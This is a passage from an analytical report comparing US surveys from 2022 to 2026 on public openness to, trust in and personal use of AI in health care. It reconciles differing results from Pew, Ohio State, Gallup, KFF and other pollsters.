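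Even so, this is the clearest sign in Pew's surveys that a particular worry about AI in health care has grown. It would also fit a fall in openness, since people who expect AI to expose their medical information have a reason to keep it out of their care. Ohio State published no 2026 figure on data privacy, so its polls cannot confirm this.

### A market research study on trust

A study by the research companies Reach3 Insights and Rival Technologies had a result that appears very similar to Ohio State's. Angus Reid Forum USA's blog post about the study, *Americans Skip the Bot Doc*, reports that 44% of Americans trusted AI in health care in 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The 2026 figure is based on answers from 1,043 people.

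The two sets of figures come from separate surveys on different subjects, but they are easy to confuse because both start at 52% in 2024 and both 2026 samples were close to 1,000. A person can trust AI to read a scan but still prefer a doctor to do it, or be open to AI without having decided whether to trust it. Similar falls over similar periods in two separate surveys are better evidence than a fall in either one alone.

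The post doesn't give the exact question, the size of the 2024 sample or how the companies found their respondents, and it doesn't identify the survey behind the 2024 figure. If both samples were random and included about 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change would be roughly 5 points, so an eight-point fall would exceed it. That calculation doesn't apply if the respondents were volunteers. Angus Reid Forum USA invites readers of the post to earn gift cards by answering surveys, which is typical of an opt-in panel.

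The 2026 figures are at least consistent with each other. Fourteen percent of respondents used AI for health and wellness, and 88% of them trusted it, compared with 38% of the rest. Together these give:

0.14 × 88% + 0.86 × 38% = 45%

That is within rounding of the reported 44%. But 14% is low for use. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults used a chatbot and that 55% of those users did so to get health information quickly, or about 28% of all adults. The companies may have asked a narrower question, or their sample may have included unusually few AI users. If so, the 2026 trust figure is too low, and part of the fall since 2024 could be a difference between samples. The post's headline also refers to a decline in adoption, but the post gives no earlier figure for use.

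Press coverage can make two polls look like four with the same result. EMARKETER's *Consumer trust in AI healthcare slips as familiarity proves key* covers the same Reach3 and Rival study, so it does not add a second measurement. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) covers the Ohio State survey, although its results concern openness and efficiency, not trust.

### How Pew and Ohio State could both be right

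The simplest explanation for the difference between the two polls is their timing. Pew did not ask its question in 2024. If optimism rose before Ohio State's first poll that May and then fell by about the same amount, Pew's results would be almost level.

There is some reason to expect that more people came to accept AI in health care after 2022, as AI became more familiar. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks before Pew Research Center's first wave. In that survey, 77% of respondents had heard nothing at all about AI that detects skin cancer, and 68% had heard nothing about chatbots for mental health. Pew also found that people who had heard more about AI were more comfortable with it. Half of those who had heard a lot were comfortable with AI in their own care, while 70% of those who had heard nothing were uncomfortable.

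By June 2026, when Pew Research Center found that about half of adults used a chatbot, familiarity with AI had grown much further, but comfort had not. Comfort would have been only one point higher than in 2022 even if everyone who was unsure had chosen "comfortable." Either the link between knowing about AI and accepting it weakened, or people who liked technology had been the first to hear about AI.

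Opinion about AI in general also gives little support for a large rise. SSRS reports that in Pew's June 2026 poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Those two readings don't show when the concern grew. Medical AI could have become more popular for a time while AI in general became less so, though that would still go against the longer trend.

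Most of the 13-point difference between Pew's 39% comfortable in 2022 and Ohio State's 52% open in 2024 would come from the change of question, so the two polls do not form a single series. In 2026, Ohio State found 42% open and Pew found 30% comfortable five months later, so the openness question seems to produce answers about 12 points more favorable. Adding 12 points to Pew's 39% gives an estimated 51% open in 2022, almost the same as in 2024. If the 2022 question had offered "not sure", comfort would have been about 34%, and the estimate for openness would be 46%.

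On this rough calculation, openness rose by 1 to 6 points from 2022 to 2024, then fell by 10. The gap between the questions may have changed over time, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several points. But it suggests that a temporary rise can explain only part of the difference between the polls.

The end dates also differ, since Ohio State interviewed people in January 2026 and Pew in June. Opinion could have recovered in between, especially if some event in January had briefly made people wary. But it would have had to regain most of ten points in five months, and the fact that 30% were comfortable in June does not suggest that the public had just warmed to AI.

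A better explanation is that the polls measured different opinions. Pew's question on outcomes is about patients in general, and people can expect AI to help patients without wanting it in their own care. A patient who believes software reads scans accurately may still want to hear the result from a doctor. Openness can therefore fall while expectations about health stay the same. Answers to Pew's question on comfort, which is closer to openness, are consistent with a moderate fall.

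This explanation accounts less well for Ohio State's other trend. The share who believed AI can make some health processes more efficient fell by nine points, and this too is a belief about what AI can do rather than a preference about one's own care. Someone could stop believing that AI saves time without changing their mind about its effect on health. But both beliefs and preferences declined in Ohio State's polling, while answers to Pew's main belief question hardly changed.

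Pew's question also specifies diagnosis and treatment, which leaves respondents less to imagine. Ohio State's phrase about AI as part of a person's care could have made people think of note-taking software in 2024 and a chatbot giving medical advice in 2026. That change would lower openness even if people's opinions of both uses stayed the same. Pew's question has a similar problem, since "AI" itself meant something different to most people in December 2022, but the tasks it specifies stayed the same.

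Differences between the samples matter much less. Pew interviewed in English and Spanish and Ohio State only in English, but each used much the same approach in both of its waves. Chance matters more, because Ohio State's ten-point fall has a range of about 5 to 15 points, so the true fall could be half the published one. Pew's results on comfort are consistent with a fall of up to nine points, before accounting for chance error. A real decline of five to nine points in people's willingness to have AI in their own care would therefore fit both polls, even without a rise before 2024.

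## Polls about particular tasks and safeguards

Most Americans accept some medical uses of AI and reject others, and far more accept AI when a person checks its work. In the 2026 polls, the share of favorable answers ranged from about a quarter to over three-quarters, depending on the question. As the hospital describes it, Ohio State's question on openness mentioned neither a task nor a safeguard, so respondents had to imagine their own.

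### Eight tasks in one survey

In June 2026, Yam and colleagues surveyed 3,488 adults about eight health care tasks. For each task, respondents could accept AI doing it entirely on its own, accept AI only if a human did a final review, or reject any use of AI.

Translating for a patient was the most widely accepted task, with 78% open to it, including 52% who wanted human review and 26% who would let AI do it alone. Another 12% wanted no AI in translation, which leaves about 10% who were unsure or did not answer. A solid majority also accepted AI for scheduling, and most of them also wanted a person to check it. *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (Heath, 2026) lists note-taking during visits among the administrative tasks people accepted.

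Support was lower for medical tasks, though about half or more accepted AI that analyzes or explains scans and lab results if a human reviews its work. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* (2026) puts the share at more than half for both scans and lab tests. Support was lower still for diagnosis, and few people would let AI diagnose on its own.

Decisions on insurance claims were the least popular use. Forty-six percent wanted AI to have no part in them, and 5% would let AI decide alone. Forty percent of White adults accepted some role for AI, as did 45% of Hispanic adults, 39% of Black adults and 65% of Asian adults. Weighting those figures by group size gives a national estimate of about 42%, which matches Ohio State's figure for openness by coincidence.

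The public was almost evenly divided on using AI in claims, and nearly everyone who accepted it wanted a person to review the decision. Heath's article reports that people aren't comfortable with AI in diagnosis or claims even with a human in the loop, which is too strong for claims.

The low result for claims probably reflects distrust of insurers as well as of AI. At least half of adults had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle AI in health care, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*. The same was true of AI companies and the government. Adults had more confidence in doctors, with 26% highly confident, 34% somewhat confident and 25% with little or no confidence. A patient may therefore accept a program in a doctor's office but object to it at an insurer.

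People already judged medical AI by task before chatbots were common. In Pew's December 2022 survey, 59% of adults did not want AI-driven surgical robots used in their own care, although a majority considered them a medical advance, IT-Online reported. Respondents were more open to AI that screens for skin cancer. The pattern extends beyond medicine. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* found that Americans are comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring jobs such as proofreading, but less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes or driving their taxi.

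### Differences by income and education

People with higher incomes and more education were more open to AI on all eight of Pew's tasks. For example, 86% of upper-income adults accepted AI for prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

On the separate question about AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, 43% of upper-income adults were comfortable, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Pasquini reports that 41% of people with a postgraduate degree and 34% of other college graduates were comfortable. Those two groups make up a little over a third of adults, and the national figure was 30%, so the average for everyone else must have been about 26%. Even among postgraduates, most (53%) were uncomfortable.

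Lower-income adults were also less likely to think AI would improve patients' health (a quarter, compared with 55% of upper-income adults). That could explain much of their reluctance, though the survey cannot show whether low expectations cause discomfort or result from it.

Because of these gaps, the level of openness in Ohio State's survey depends partly on the mix of respondents. SSRS limits this effect by weighting its samples by education. Its published methods do not list income as a weighting trait, but income and education are correlated closely enough that a large error from omitting income is unlikely.

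### Being told about AI and having a say

Many people who accept AI in their care still want to know about it. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% of adults in the June survey said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care. Sixteen percent said it was somewhat important, and only 7% considered it unimportant.

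Pew also asked half the sample, 1,737 people, whether a provider or their office should tell them about the use of AI in six tasks. The margin of error for a half-sample of that size is about 2.6 points.

| Task done with AI | Should tell me | No need to tell me | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyze medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
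| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

People generally most want to be told about the uses they are least ready to allow, but they can want to be told about a use without opposing it. In Ohio State's 2024 poll, 70% were comfortable with AI taking notes, and in Pew's poll, 72% wanted to be told about it. If both figures describe the same public, at least four in ten adults are comfortable with AI note-taking and want to know when it happens.

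These shares would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned an extra form to sign or a longer visit, because asking for more information in a survey takes no effort. Still, a third saw no need to be told about scheduling, so people were not simply agreeing to everything.

The task also mattered more to White adults than to Black adults. Pew Research Center reports that 86% of White adults wanted to be told if AI was used in a diagnosis and 57% if it was used in scheduling, a gap of 29 points. Among Black adults the figures were 64% and 46%, a gap of 18 points, and about 15% were unsure about each use.

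In the same survey, 53% of respondents said they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, 16% said they had some, and 17% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. Asked to choose between two statements, 63% said they would like more say and 21% said they were comfortable with what they had.

Most people also don't know whether AI has played any part in their care. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults whether, to the best of their knowledge, any provider had ever used AI in their care, and 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Some of the 37% are probably mistaken, since over 80% of physicians told the American Medical Association that they use AI professionally. Of the people who said yes, 22%, or less than 4% of all adults, understood extremely or very well how their provider had used it.

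When a pollster asks people about AI in their care, at most about one in six can knowingly draw on experience as a patient. The rest have to imagine it or rely on what they have read and their own use of chatbots. Opinions formed this way can change quickly even if nothing changes in clinics.

### The Gallup and ARISE polls

Two polls published within six weeks of each other in late 2026 seem contradictory. One found that over half of Americans were comfortable with AI in medical decisions, while the other found that only about a quarter were comfortable with providers using AI at all.

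The higher figure comes from Gallup. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them. Gallup also asked primary care clinicians to judge their patients' views. *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% thought their patients were comfortable, 20 points below the public's own figure, which was therefore about 56%.

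The 36% is a guess about patients, so it does not measure how clinicians themselves feel about AI. The headline of Thompson (2026), *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, could easily lead readers to think it does.

Vaidya says patients are getting more comfortable with AI decisions. If that claim is based on an earlier Gallup poll with the same wording, it is evidence against a general decline in acceptance like the one Ohio State reported. Alternatively, people may have become more confident in supervised AI while growing warier of AI in general.

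The lower figure comes from ARISE, a research network whose Stanford-led study appeared in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, analyzed a survey of US adults, weighted to represent the country. About a quarter were comfortable with health care providers using AI, and nearly a third were neutral. The remaining four in ten or slightly more were uncomfortable or gave no answer.

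Neutral answers were common throughout the study. Forty-four percent of respondents were neutral on AI second opinions for physicians, and 40.3% picked the middle of the scale when asked to compare their trust in AI with their trust in clinicians as sources of health information. Handler and colleagues take this to mean that many people could still be persuaded either way. But some may have chosen the midpoint because they had never thought about the subject, or because their answer would depend on the details.

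Education mattered here too, with 46.3% of college graduates favoring AI second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma. About a third of the sample had already used AI for health care, and their attitudes were much more favorable than everyone else's. For example, 36.6% of them trusted AI a lot or a great deal to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of non-users. As Handler and colleagues point out, a single survey cannot show whether using AI made people more trusting or trusting people were more likely to use it.

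After a correction for multiple comparisons, the study found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance status or overall health. Small differences may still exist, because a survey can easily miss them.

### Why the results range so widely

The table compares the main questions. The figures for Pew's tasks combine people who accept AI with review and people who accept it without review, unless otherwise noted.

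| Question | Source | Human check in the question | Favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to AI translating for a patient | Yam and colleagues, 3,488 adults | Offered as an option | 78% |
| Comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions | Gallup, US adults, reported by Vaidya | Clinician can review and override | About 56% |
| Open to AI analyzing scans and lab results | Yam and colleagues, 3,488 adults | Required | More than half |
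| Open to AI having a role in insurance claims | Yam and colleagues, 3,488 adults | Offered as an option | About 42%, estimated |
| Open to AI as part of their own care | SSRS for Ohio State, 1,007 adults | None in the published description | 42% |
| Comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment | Yam and colleagues, 3,488 adults | None | 30% |
| Open to AI translating alone | Yam and colleagues, 3,488 adults | Excluded | 26% |
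| Comfortable with providers using AI | Handler and colleagues, US adults | None | About 25% |

Human review makes the largest difference. The clearest evidence is Pew's translation question, because the same people considered AI with and without human review at the same time. A hospital that translated with AI alone would have the support of 26% of adults, and adding a final human check could raise that to 78%. Some of that gap may come from the question's format, since people offered two extremes and a compromise tend to pick the compromise. If Pew had offered only "AI alone" and "no AI", some of the 52% who chose the middle option would presumably have accepted AI alone.

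Clinician review probably also explains much of the difference between Gallup's 56% and Pew's 30%. Both questions concern diagnosis and treatment. AI has a larger role in Gallup's question because it makes the decision, but a clinician can overrule it. This comparison is less exact than the one on translation because the pollsters, dates and answer options differed.

The safeguards also differ slightly. A clinician who can review a decision might rarely do so, while Pew's wording has a human complete a final review every time. Neither question specifies how careful the review is, so people who accept AI "with human review" may be picturing a doctor who reads everything closely, which a busy clinic might not provide.

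The answer options also matter. The ARISE survey let people be neutral, and about 37% of those who took a side were comfortable. The equivalent figure for Pew's 2026 question is 33%. The two results are fairly close, and both are well below Gallup's figure. United States of Care (2025), a health policy organization, reported an even lower number when people identified their feelings about AI in health care. In that poll, 17% were comfortable, 26% optimistic, 27% uncertain, 26% concerned and 15% excited. These answers add up to 111%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. Many people who would answer "comfortable" to a direct question would not pick that word from a list.

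The choice of verb has a similar effect. In the ARISE study, the figures for users and non-users imply that about 19% of all adults trusted AI a lot or a great deal to interpret lab or imaging results. In Pew's survey, more than half were open to AI doing almost the same job. These results are compatible, because a person who doubts a program may still be content for a clinic to use it if a clinician checks its work.

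Small changes in how a task is described can also affect people's answers. Wolters Kluwer's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension* reports that seven in ten patients were comfortable with AI "as part of obtaining prior authorizations", the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. In Pew's survey, only an estimated 42% accepted AI in claims decisions. In Wolters Kluwer's wording, AI helps to get a treatment approved, while in Pew's it helps to decide whether the insurer pays. Another possible reason for the gap is that Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals and so has an interest in favorable results. In its survey, patients aged 55 and over were less comfortable than younger ones, the opposite of Pew's result on diagnosis and treatment.

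Answers about medicines vary in the same way. In Pew's survey, majorities at every income level accepted AI for ordering refills. But in Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults published in May, 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Adjusting a medicine requires a new decision, while a refill repeats one that a doctor has already made. The phrase "only trust a human provider" also presents AI as a substitute for the doctor, which gives people who would accept it as the doctor's assistant little opportunity to say so.

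### What this means for a general question

The 42% figure for openness to AI in one's own care does not measure acceptance of any particular use. If Pew's and Ohio State's figures describe the same public, at least 36% of adults would accept AI translation for a patient but do not call themselves open to AI in their own care. A hospital that used the 42% to estimate support for its translation service would badly underestimate it, and if the hospital used the same figure for a plan to let AI make decisions without review, it would overestimate support by even more.

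The task figures also give an idea of how far openness could fall if people simply pictured a different use of AI in 2026 than in 2024. The size of the fall would depend on how many people switched and how differently they judge the two uses:

change in openness = share who switch × (acceptance of the new use − acceptance of the old use)

Acceptance is 78% for translation and about 42% for a role in insurance claims, a difference of 36 points. A ten-point fall would require 28% of adults to switch from picturing translation to picturing a role in claims. Only 14% would have to switch if they instead pictured AI deciding claims alone, which 5% accept. News coverage of insurers' algorithms or of chatbots that replace doctors could plausibly cause such a shift over 20 months.

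This example illustrates how sensitive the question is, but there is no direct evidence that such a switch happened. Many respondents may not picture a task and may just report their general feeling about AI and medicine. A vague question works reasonably well for them, and repeating it with the same wording would show whether that feeling has cooled. The size of the wording effects is therefore more reason to doubt the 42% figure than the fall from 52%, as long as Ohio State kept its question the same.

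Ohio State could have distinguished between these possibilities by asking people to rate their acceptance of AI for note-taking, scan reading, diagnosis and insurance claims. Under SSRS's pricing rules, a rating scale covering all four would have cost the hospital no more than a single question. If acceptance of all four had fallen, that would have suggested a general loss of goodwill. If acceptance of each had held steady while openness fell, the most likely explanation would have been that people had begun to picture something different when they heard "AI".

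## Surveys of people's own use of AI for health

The Ohio State survey's most repeated finding on self-directed use is that 51% used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. The figure probably describes people who use AI, which would make the share of all adults about a quarter or less. Other surveys still show that self-directed use grew quickly over roughly the same period that openness to AI in health care fell. Many people who ask chatbots about their health have doubts about the answers, and a large share of the younger ones are not comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment.

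### Who the 51% are

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reports the 51% as a share of "adults surveyed", and the narrator of its video describes it as half of Americans. CIDRAP also reports the 51% as a share of all respondents, but it reports the purposes of use as shares of those who use AI. The SSRS notice does not mention the figure.

Other pollsters asked about similar purposes and stated which respondents their percentages were based on, which helps to settle the matter. The table compares Ohio State's figures with results from Pew's June survey, reported in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). The last column covers people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days. Its figures come from a survey by the polling firm Gallup and the nonprofit group West Health, described in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement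 Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese).

| Purpose | Ohio State, base unclear | All adults, June 2026 | Chatbot users, June 2026 | Recent users of AI for health, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand symptoms | 62% | 25% | 50% | 58% |
| Explain test results or a diagnosis | 44% | 20% (lab results) | 39% (lab results) | 44% (medical information) |
| Compare or learn about treatments | 25% | 22% | 44% | Not published |
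| Prepare for an appointment | 20% | Not asked | Not asked | Not published |

If Ohio State's 62% were a share of all adults, it would be more than double the Pew figure for a similar purpose. It would also exceed the 49% of adults who told Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they ever use a chatbot. Using a broader definition of AI, Raynes and Maese report that about 70% of adults had used an AI tool for some purpose. For the share to reach 62%, almost nine in ten of those people would have to use AI for their symptoms.

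The figures for each purpose are therefore much more plausible as shares of AI users than as shares of all adults. They don't show whether Ohio State counted everyone who uses AI or only those who use it for health. The figures for symptoms and test results are closest to those for people who recently used AI for health, but the figure for treatments is lower than either comparison would suggest. Ohio State's item on treatments included help in making a decision, so people who only read about the options may not have selected it.

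The 51% probably has the same base, although Ohio State presents it as a share of adults. If it were a share of all adults, practically every chatbot user in the country would have made an important health decision without a professional. The calculation for a narrower base is simple:

share of all adults = 51% × share of adults in the base

| Possible base | Share of adults in the base | Implied share of all adults |
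|---|---|---|
| All adults | 100% | 51% |
| Adults who ever use a chatbot | 49% | 25% |
| Adults who used AI for health in the past year | 32% | 16% |

The last two rows are illustrations that use base sizes from other polls, 49% from Pew Research Center and 32% from KFF. Ohio State has not published how many of its respondents used AI or how it identified them. The country has about 260 million adults, so the first and last rows differ by about 90 million people.

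Having fewer respondents also makes the 51% less precise. If half the sample used AI, about 490 people answered the question, and the margin of error is roughly 5 points instead of 3.5. The true figure for AI users could then be between 46% and 56%, so "half" describes it better than "most".

KFF's results support the lower figures in the table. In its poll of 1,343 adults from February 24 to March 2, 2026, 29% had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, and 58% of those users later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Those who didn't follow up make up about 12% of all adults. The share who made a decision without a provider could be higher, because a person who asked a chatbot ten questions and took only one to a doctor could report following up and still have made a decision alone.

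The published results also don't define "important". Almost anyone would consider changing the dose of a medicine important, but some people might not say the same of a new diet. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* gives some idea of what people do after consulting a chatbot. Rock Health, which invests in and advises digital health companies, surveyed 8,000 adults in December 2025, matching them to the census by age, income and other traits. Among those who had used a chatbot for health information, 40% then consulted a provider, 32% tried a new health behavior and 18% adjusted their medications. Those who adjusted their medications made up about 6% of all respondents, though some of them may have spoken to a doctor first.

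### Growth in use since 2024

KFF has the best trend, because it asked how often people use AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice in both June 2024 and May 2026. The first poll came weeks after Ohio State's first wave, and the second came four months after Ohio State's second. The full answers from KFF show where the growth occurred:

| Use of AI for health information and advice | June 2024 | May 2026 |
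|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

The share of people using AI for health at least once a month rose from 17% in 2024 to 29% in 2026. The 2026 figure has a margin of error of 3 points. If the 2024 margin was the same, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so the 12-point rise is too large to be due to chance.

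Daily use, however, barely changed. Most of the growth came from people who use a chatbot occasionally, perhaps when a test result arrives or a child has a rash. These people are not necessarily enthusiastic about AI, which helps explain how their numbers could grow while openness fell.

In May, about 60% of adults said they used AI for health at least occasionally, but in a KFF survey two or three months earlier, only 32% said they had done so in the past year. Use can't have doubled in that time. Some people probably choose "occasionally" when they have tried something once or would be willing to try it. The monthly figures are more reliable because they refer to a definite frequency.

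General chatbot use also grew. In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked adults "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and 33% said they had. In 2026 it asked "Do you ever use" one, and 49% said yes in February and 51% in June. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up would count as a user under the older wording but probably not under the newer one, so the real increase from August 2024 to June 2026 was probably at least 18 points.

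Rock Health reported even faster growth. The share of respondents who had ever asked a chatbot for health information doubled from 16% to 32% in the year to December 2025. The sample matched the census on several traits, but the article doesn't say that Rock Health chose people at random, and an online sample may include too many early adopters. The Angus Reid Forum USA survey is the exception among the recent ones, with only 14% of respondents using AI for health and wellness.

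Two other Pew figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure a trend. In October 2025, 22% of adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*. In June 2026, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% had ever used them for at least one of eight health reasons. The later figure includes people who rarely use a chatbot, and the question's list of examples would have reminded others of uses they had forgotten. Use may well have grown over those eight months, but probably by less than 12 points.

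For most people, chatbots still supplement other sources. In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,494 adults where they had first turned for health information in the past three months. Eight percent named AI tools, 24% named search engines, and 22% named health care professionals.

### The estimate of 14 million skipped visits

Gallup and West Health surveyed 5,660 adults from Gallup's probability-based panel between October 27 and December 22, 2025, to measure how often AI replaces a visit to a provider. Of these adults, 25% said they had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 14% said that what the AI told them led them to skip a provider visit they would otherwise have made. Raynes and Maese project that this represents about 14 million adults.

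These numbers don't fit together at first sight. A quarter of adults is about 66 million people, as West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) calculates, and 14% of 66 million is only 9 million. The projection needs a larger group of recent users. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* gives figures for all adults, which make it possible to work out the size of that group. In the past 30 days, 23% of all adults had asked AI about physical symptoms, and the same was true of 58% of recent users:

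recent users = 23% / 58% ≈ 40% of adults

The figures for nutrition, medication side effects and the other published topics all imply a base of between 39% and 42%. 14% of that base is 14 to 15 million people, which matches the projection. The 2,407 people who answered the question on skipped visits made up a similar share of the sample, 43%.

About two in five adults had used AI within a month for at least one health topic on a pollster's list, yet only one in four said they had used it for health information or advice. The list probably explains the difference. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a high-protein dinner may not think of the request as seeking health advice until a pollster mentions nutrition. Listing examples could easily add ten points or more to any poll's result, so comparing surveys that ask different questions can't establish a trend.

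West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the exact wording of the question on skipped visits. Respondents were asked whether there had been a time when they did not see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of the AI's information. West Health reports that the other 84% "still saw" a provider, but this appears to be the share who answered no. People who had no plans to see a provider that month would also have answered no, so the 84% probably includes many who did not see one.

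The 14% and Ohio State's 51% are compatible because they measure different behavior. People can make decisions without a professional that they would never have consulted one about, such as whether to try a supplement. Skipping a visit is also not necessarily a mistake. In the same survey, 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% of recent users believed it had given them unsafe advice. Both figures are weak evidence of how good the decisions were, because they rely on users' own judgments.

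### Why people ask a chatbot

People mostly use chatbots for health because they want a quick answer. The table compares the reasons people gave in two surveys. KFF asked people who had used AI for health in the past year for their major reasons, while West Health reports every reason that applied to people who had used it in the past 30 days.

| Reason | Major reason, past-year users | Any reason, past-30-day users |
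|---|---|---|
| Wanted quick answers | 65% | 71% |
| Wanted to look things up before seeing, or deciding to see, a provider | 41% | 59% |
| Preferred privacy, or felt embarrassed | 36% | 18% |
| Could not afford a visit | 19% | 14% |
| Had no provider or could not get an appointment | 18% | 16% |

Forty-two percent of Gallup's recent users wanted help outside normal business hours, and 28% of KFF's users said a major reason for using AI was that they got test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Twenty-one percent of Gallup's recent users felt that a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

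Lower-income users were more likely to turn to AI because of cost, and younger users because of difficulty getting access to a provider. In KFF's survey, 32% of users with household incomes under $40,000 gave the cost of a provider as a major reason for using AI. In Gallup's survey, 32% of recent users with incomes under $24,000 had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. Among KFF's users under 30, 38% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over.

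But cost is probably not the main reason for the growth in use, because people with low incomes aren't the heaviest users. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. KFF found monthly use of about three in ten across income groups, and Rock Health found no meaningful difference by income. The 19% who cited cost in KFF's survey are only about 6% of all adults.

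Pew Research Center found that uninsured people were more likely to get health information from chatbots, even after accounting for age, income and other factors. This gives some support to the idea that chatbots fill gaps in care. Most users, though, do have access to health care. In Rock Health's survey, chatbot users used more care of every kind than non-users did, from video visits to emergency rooms, although their health was similar.

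### Trust among users and non-users

People who use AI for health trust it far more than people who don't. KFF found that 69% of those who had used it for physical health trusted AI tools at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. Rock Health found a similar gap, 56% to 15%.

Gallup's result looks much less favorable. Among its recent users, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Part of the difference comes from Gallup's neutral option, which KFF's published answers don't include. But even among Gallup's users who expressed trust or distrust, only about half trusted the information. KFF's "a fair amount" also requires little trust, since a person can trust a chatbot that much and still check what it says. Only 4% of Gallup's recent users strongly trusted the information.

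Users value chatbots for reasons other than accuracy. In October 2025, Pew Research Center found that 48% of people who got health information from chatbots considered it highly convenient, but only 18% considered it highly accurate. In June 2026, 95% of such users told Pew the information was at least somewhat helpful. A rough explanation of a diagnosis can help someone prepare questions for a doctor even if they don't fully believe it. In Gallup's survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident talking to a provider.

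There is also some evidence that people became more comfortable with chatbots while openness fell. In June 2024, Presiado, Montero and colleagues (2024) found that 56% of adults were not confident that they could tell true from false information from chatbots. In May 2026, KFF asked about health information and advice from AI tools or chatbots, and 44% lacked that confidence. The 12-point improvement is uncertain because the questions differ. It also reflects people's confidence in their own judgment rather than in the software. In the 2024 poll, 63% of the public doubted that chatbots give accurate health information (KFF, *Most Who Use Artificial Intelligence Doubt AI Chatbots Provide Accurate Health Information*, 2024).

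### How use can rise while openness falls

Growth in chatbot use cannot lower openness by itself, because people who start using a chatbot and keep the same opinion of AI in the clinic don't change the national figure. If new users had become as trusting as existing ones, openness should have risen. KFF found a 51-point gap in trust between users and non-users, so moving 12% of adults from the second group to the first would raise national trust by about 6 points. For openness to fall, a substantial number of people, whether or not they use chatbots, must have come to like the idea of AI in their care less.

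The people who took up chatbots may be different from those who became less open to AI in their care. Pew's data partly support this. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. But the more concerned group made up 52% of adults that June, so its chatbot users were about 11% of all adults, or roughly a third of everyone who uses chatbots for health.

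The age groups give more direct evidence that use and discomfort overlap. In Pew's June survey, 44% of adults under 30 used chatbots for health, but only 23% were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment. At least 21% of adults under 30 therefore used chatbots without being comfortable with AI in their care, which is almost half of the chatbot users in that age group. Among people aged 65 and over, more were comfortable (34%) than used chatbots (17%).

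Ohio State asked the same people about their openness to AI and their use of it, so it could compare openness among users and non-users and show how many people are both open to AI and using it. The 2024 announcements include no results on self-directed use, so Ohio State may not be able to show how that overlap changed.

The surveys also give good evidence that some people use AI for health without trusting it. A third of Gallup's recent users distrusted the information they had asked for. Among KFF's users, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results, and 65% of adults who had entered such information were concerned about its privacy. People accept similar compromises with search engines and social media. Asking a chatbot takes little effort, and they can ignore the answer. Someone who uses a chatbot at home despite these doubts could easily object to a hospital relying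 on the same technology, because a wrong answer there might lead to the wrong treatment.

Cost and access could produce the same combination. A person who can't afford a doctor may use a chatbot as the best option available and still want a human doctor. The data show that some people have this motive, particularly young and low-income users, but too few to explain most of the growth. None of the surveys measured whether people with this motive were open to AI in their care.

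Control over the tool is a plausible explanation, but the least tested. Most adults want more say over AI in their care, and people who use a chatbot at home already have it. None of these surveys tested whether that control makes the chatbot more acceptable. The idea that people turn to chatbots because they feel powerless in the clinic fits the data poorly. Yam and colleagues found that 60% of White adults felt they had little or no say, compared with 40% to 43% of Hispanic, Black and Asian adults. Yet White adults were the least likely to use chatbots for health, at 29%, though their higher average age may account for some of that.

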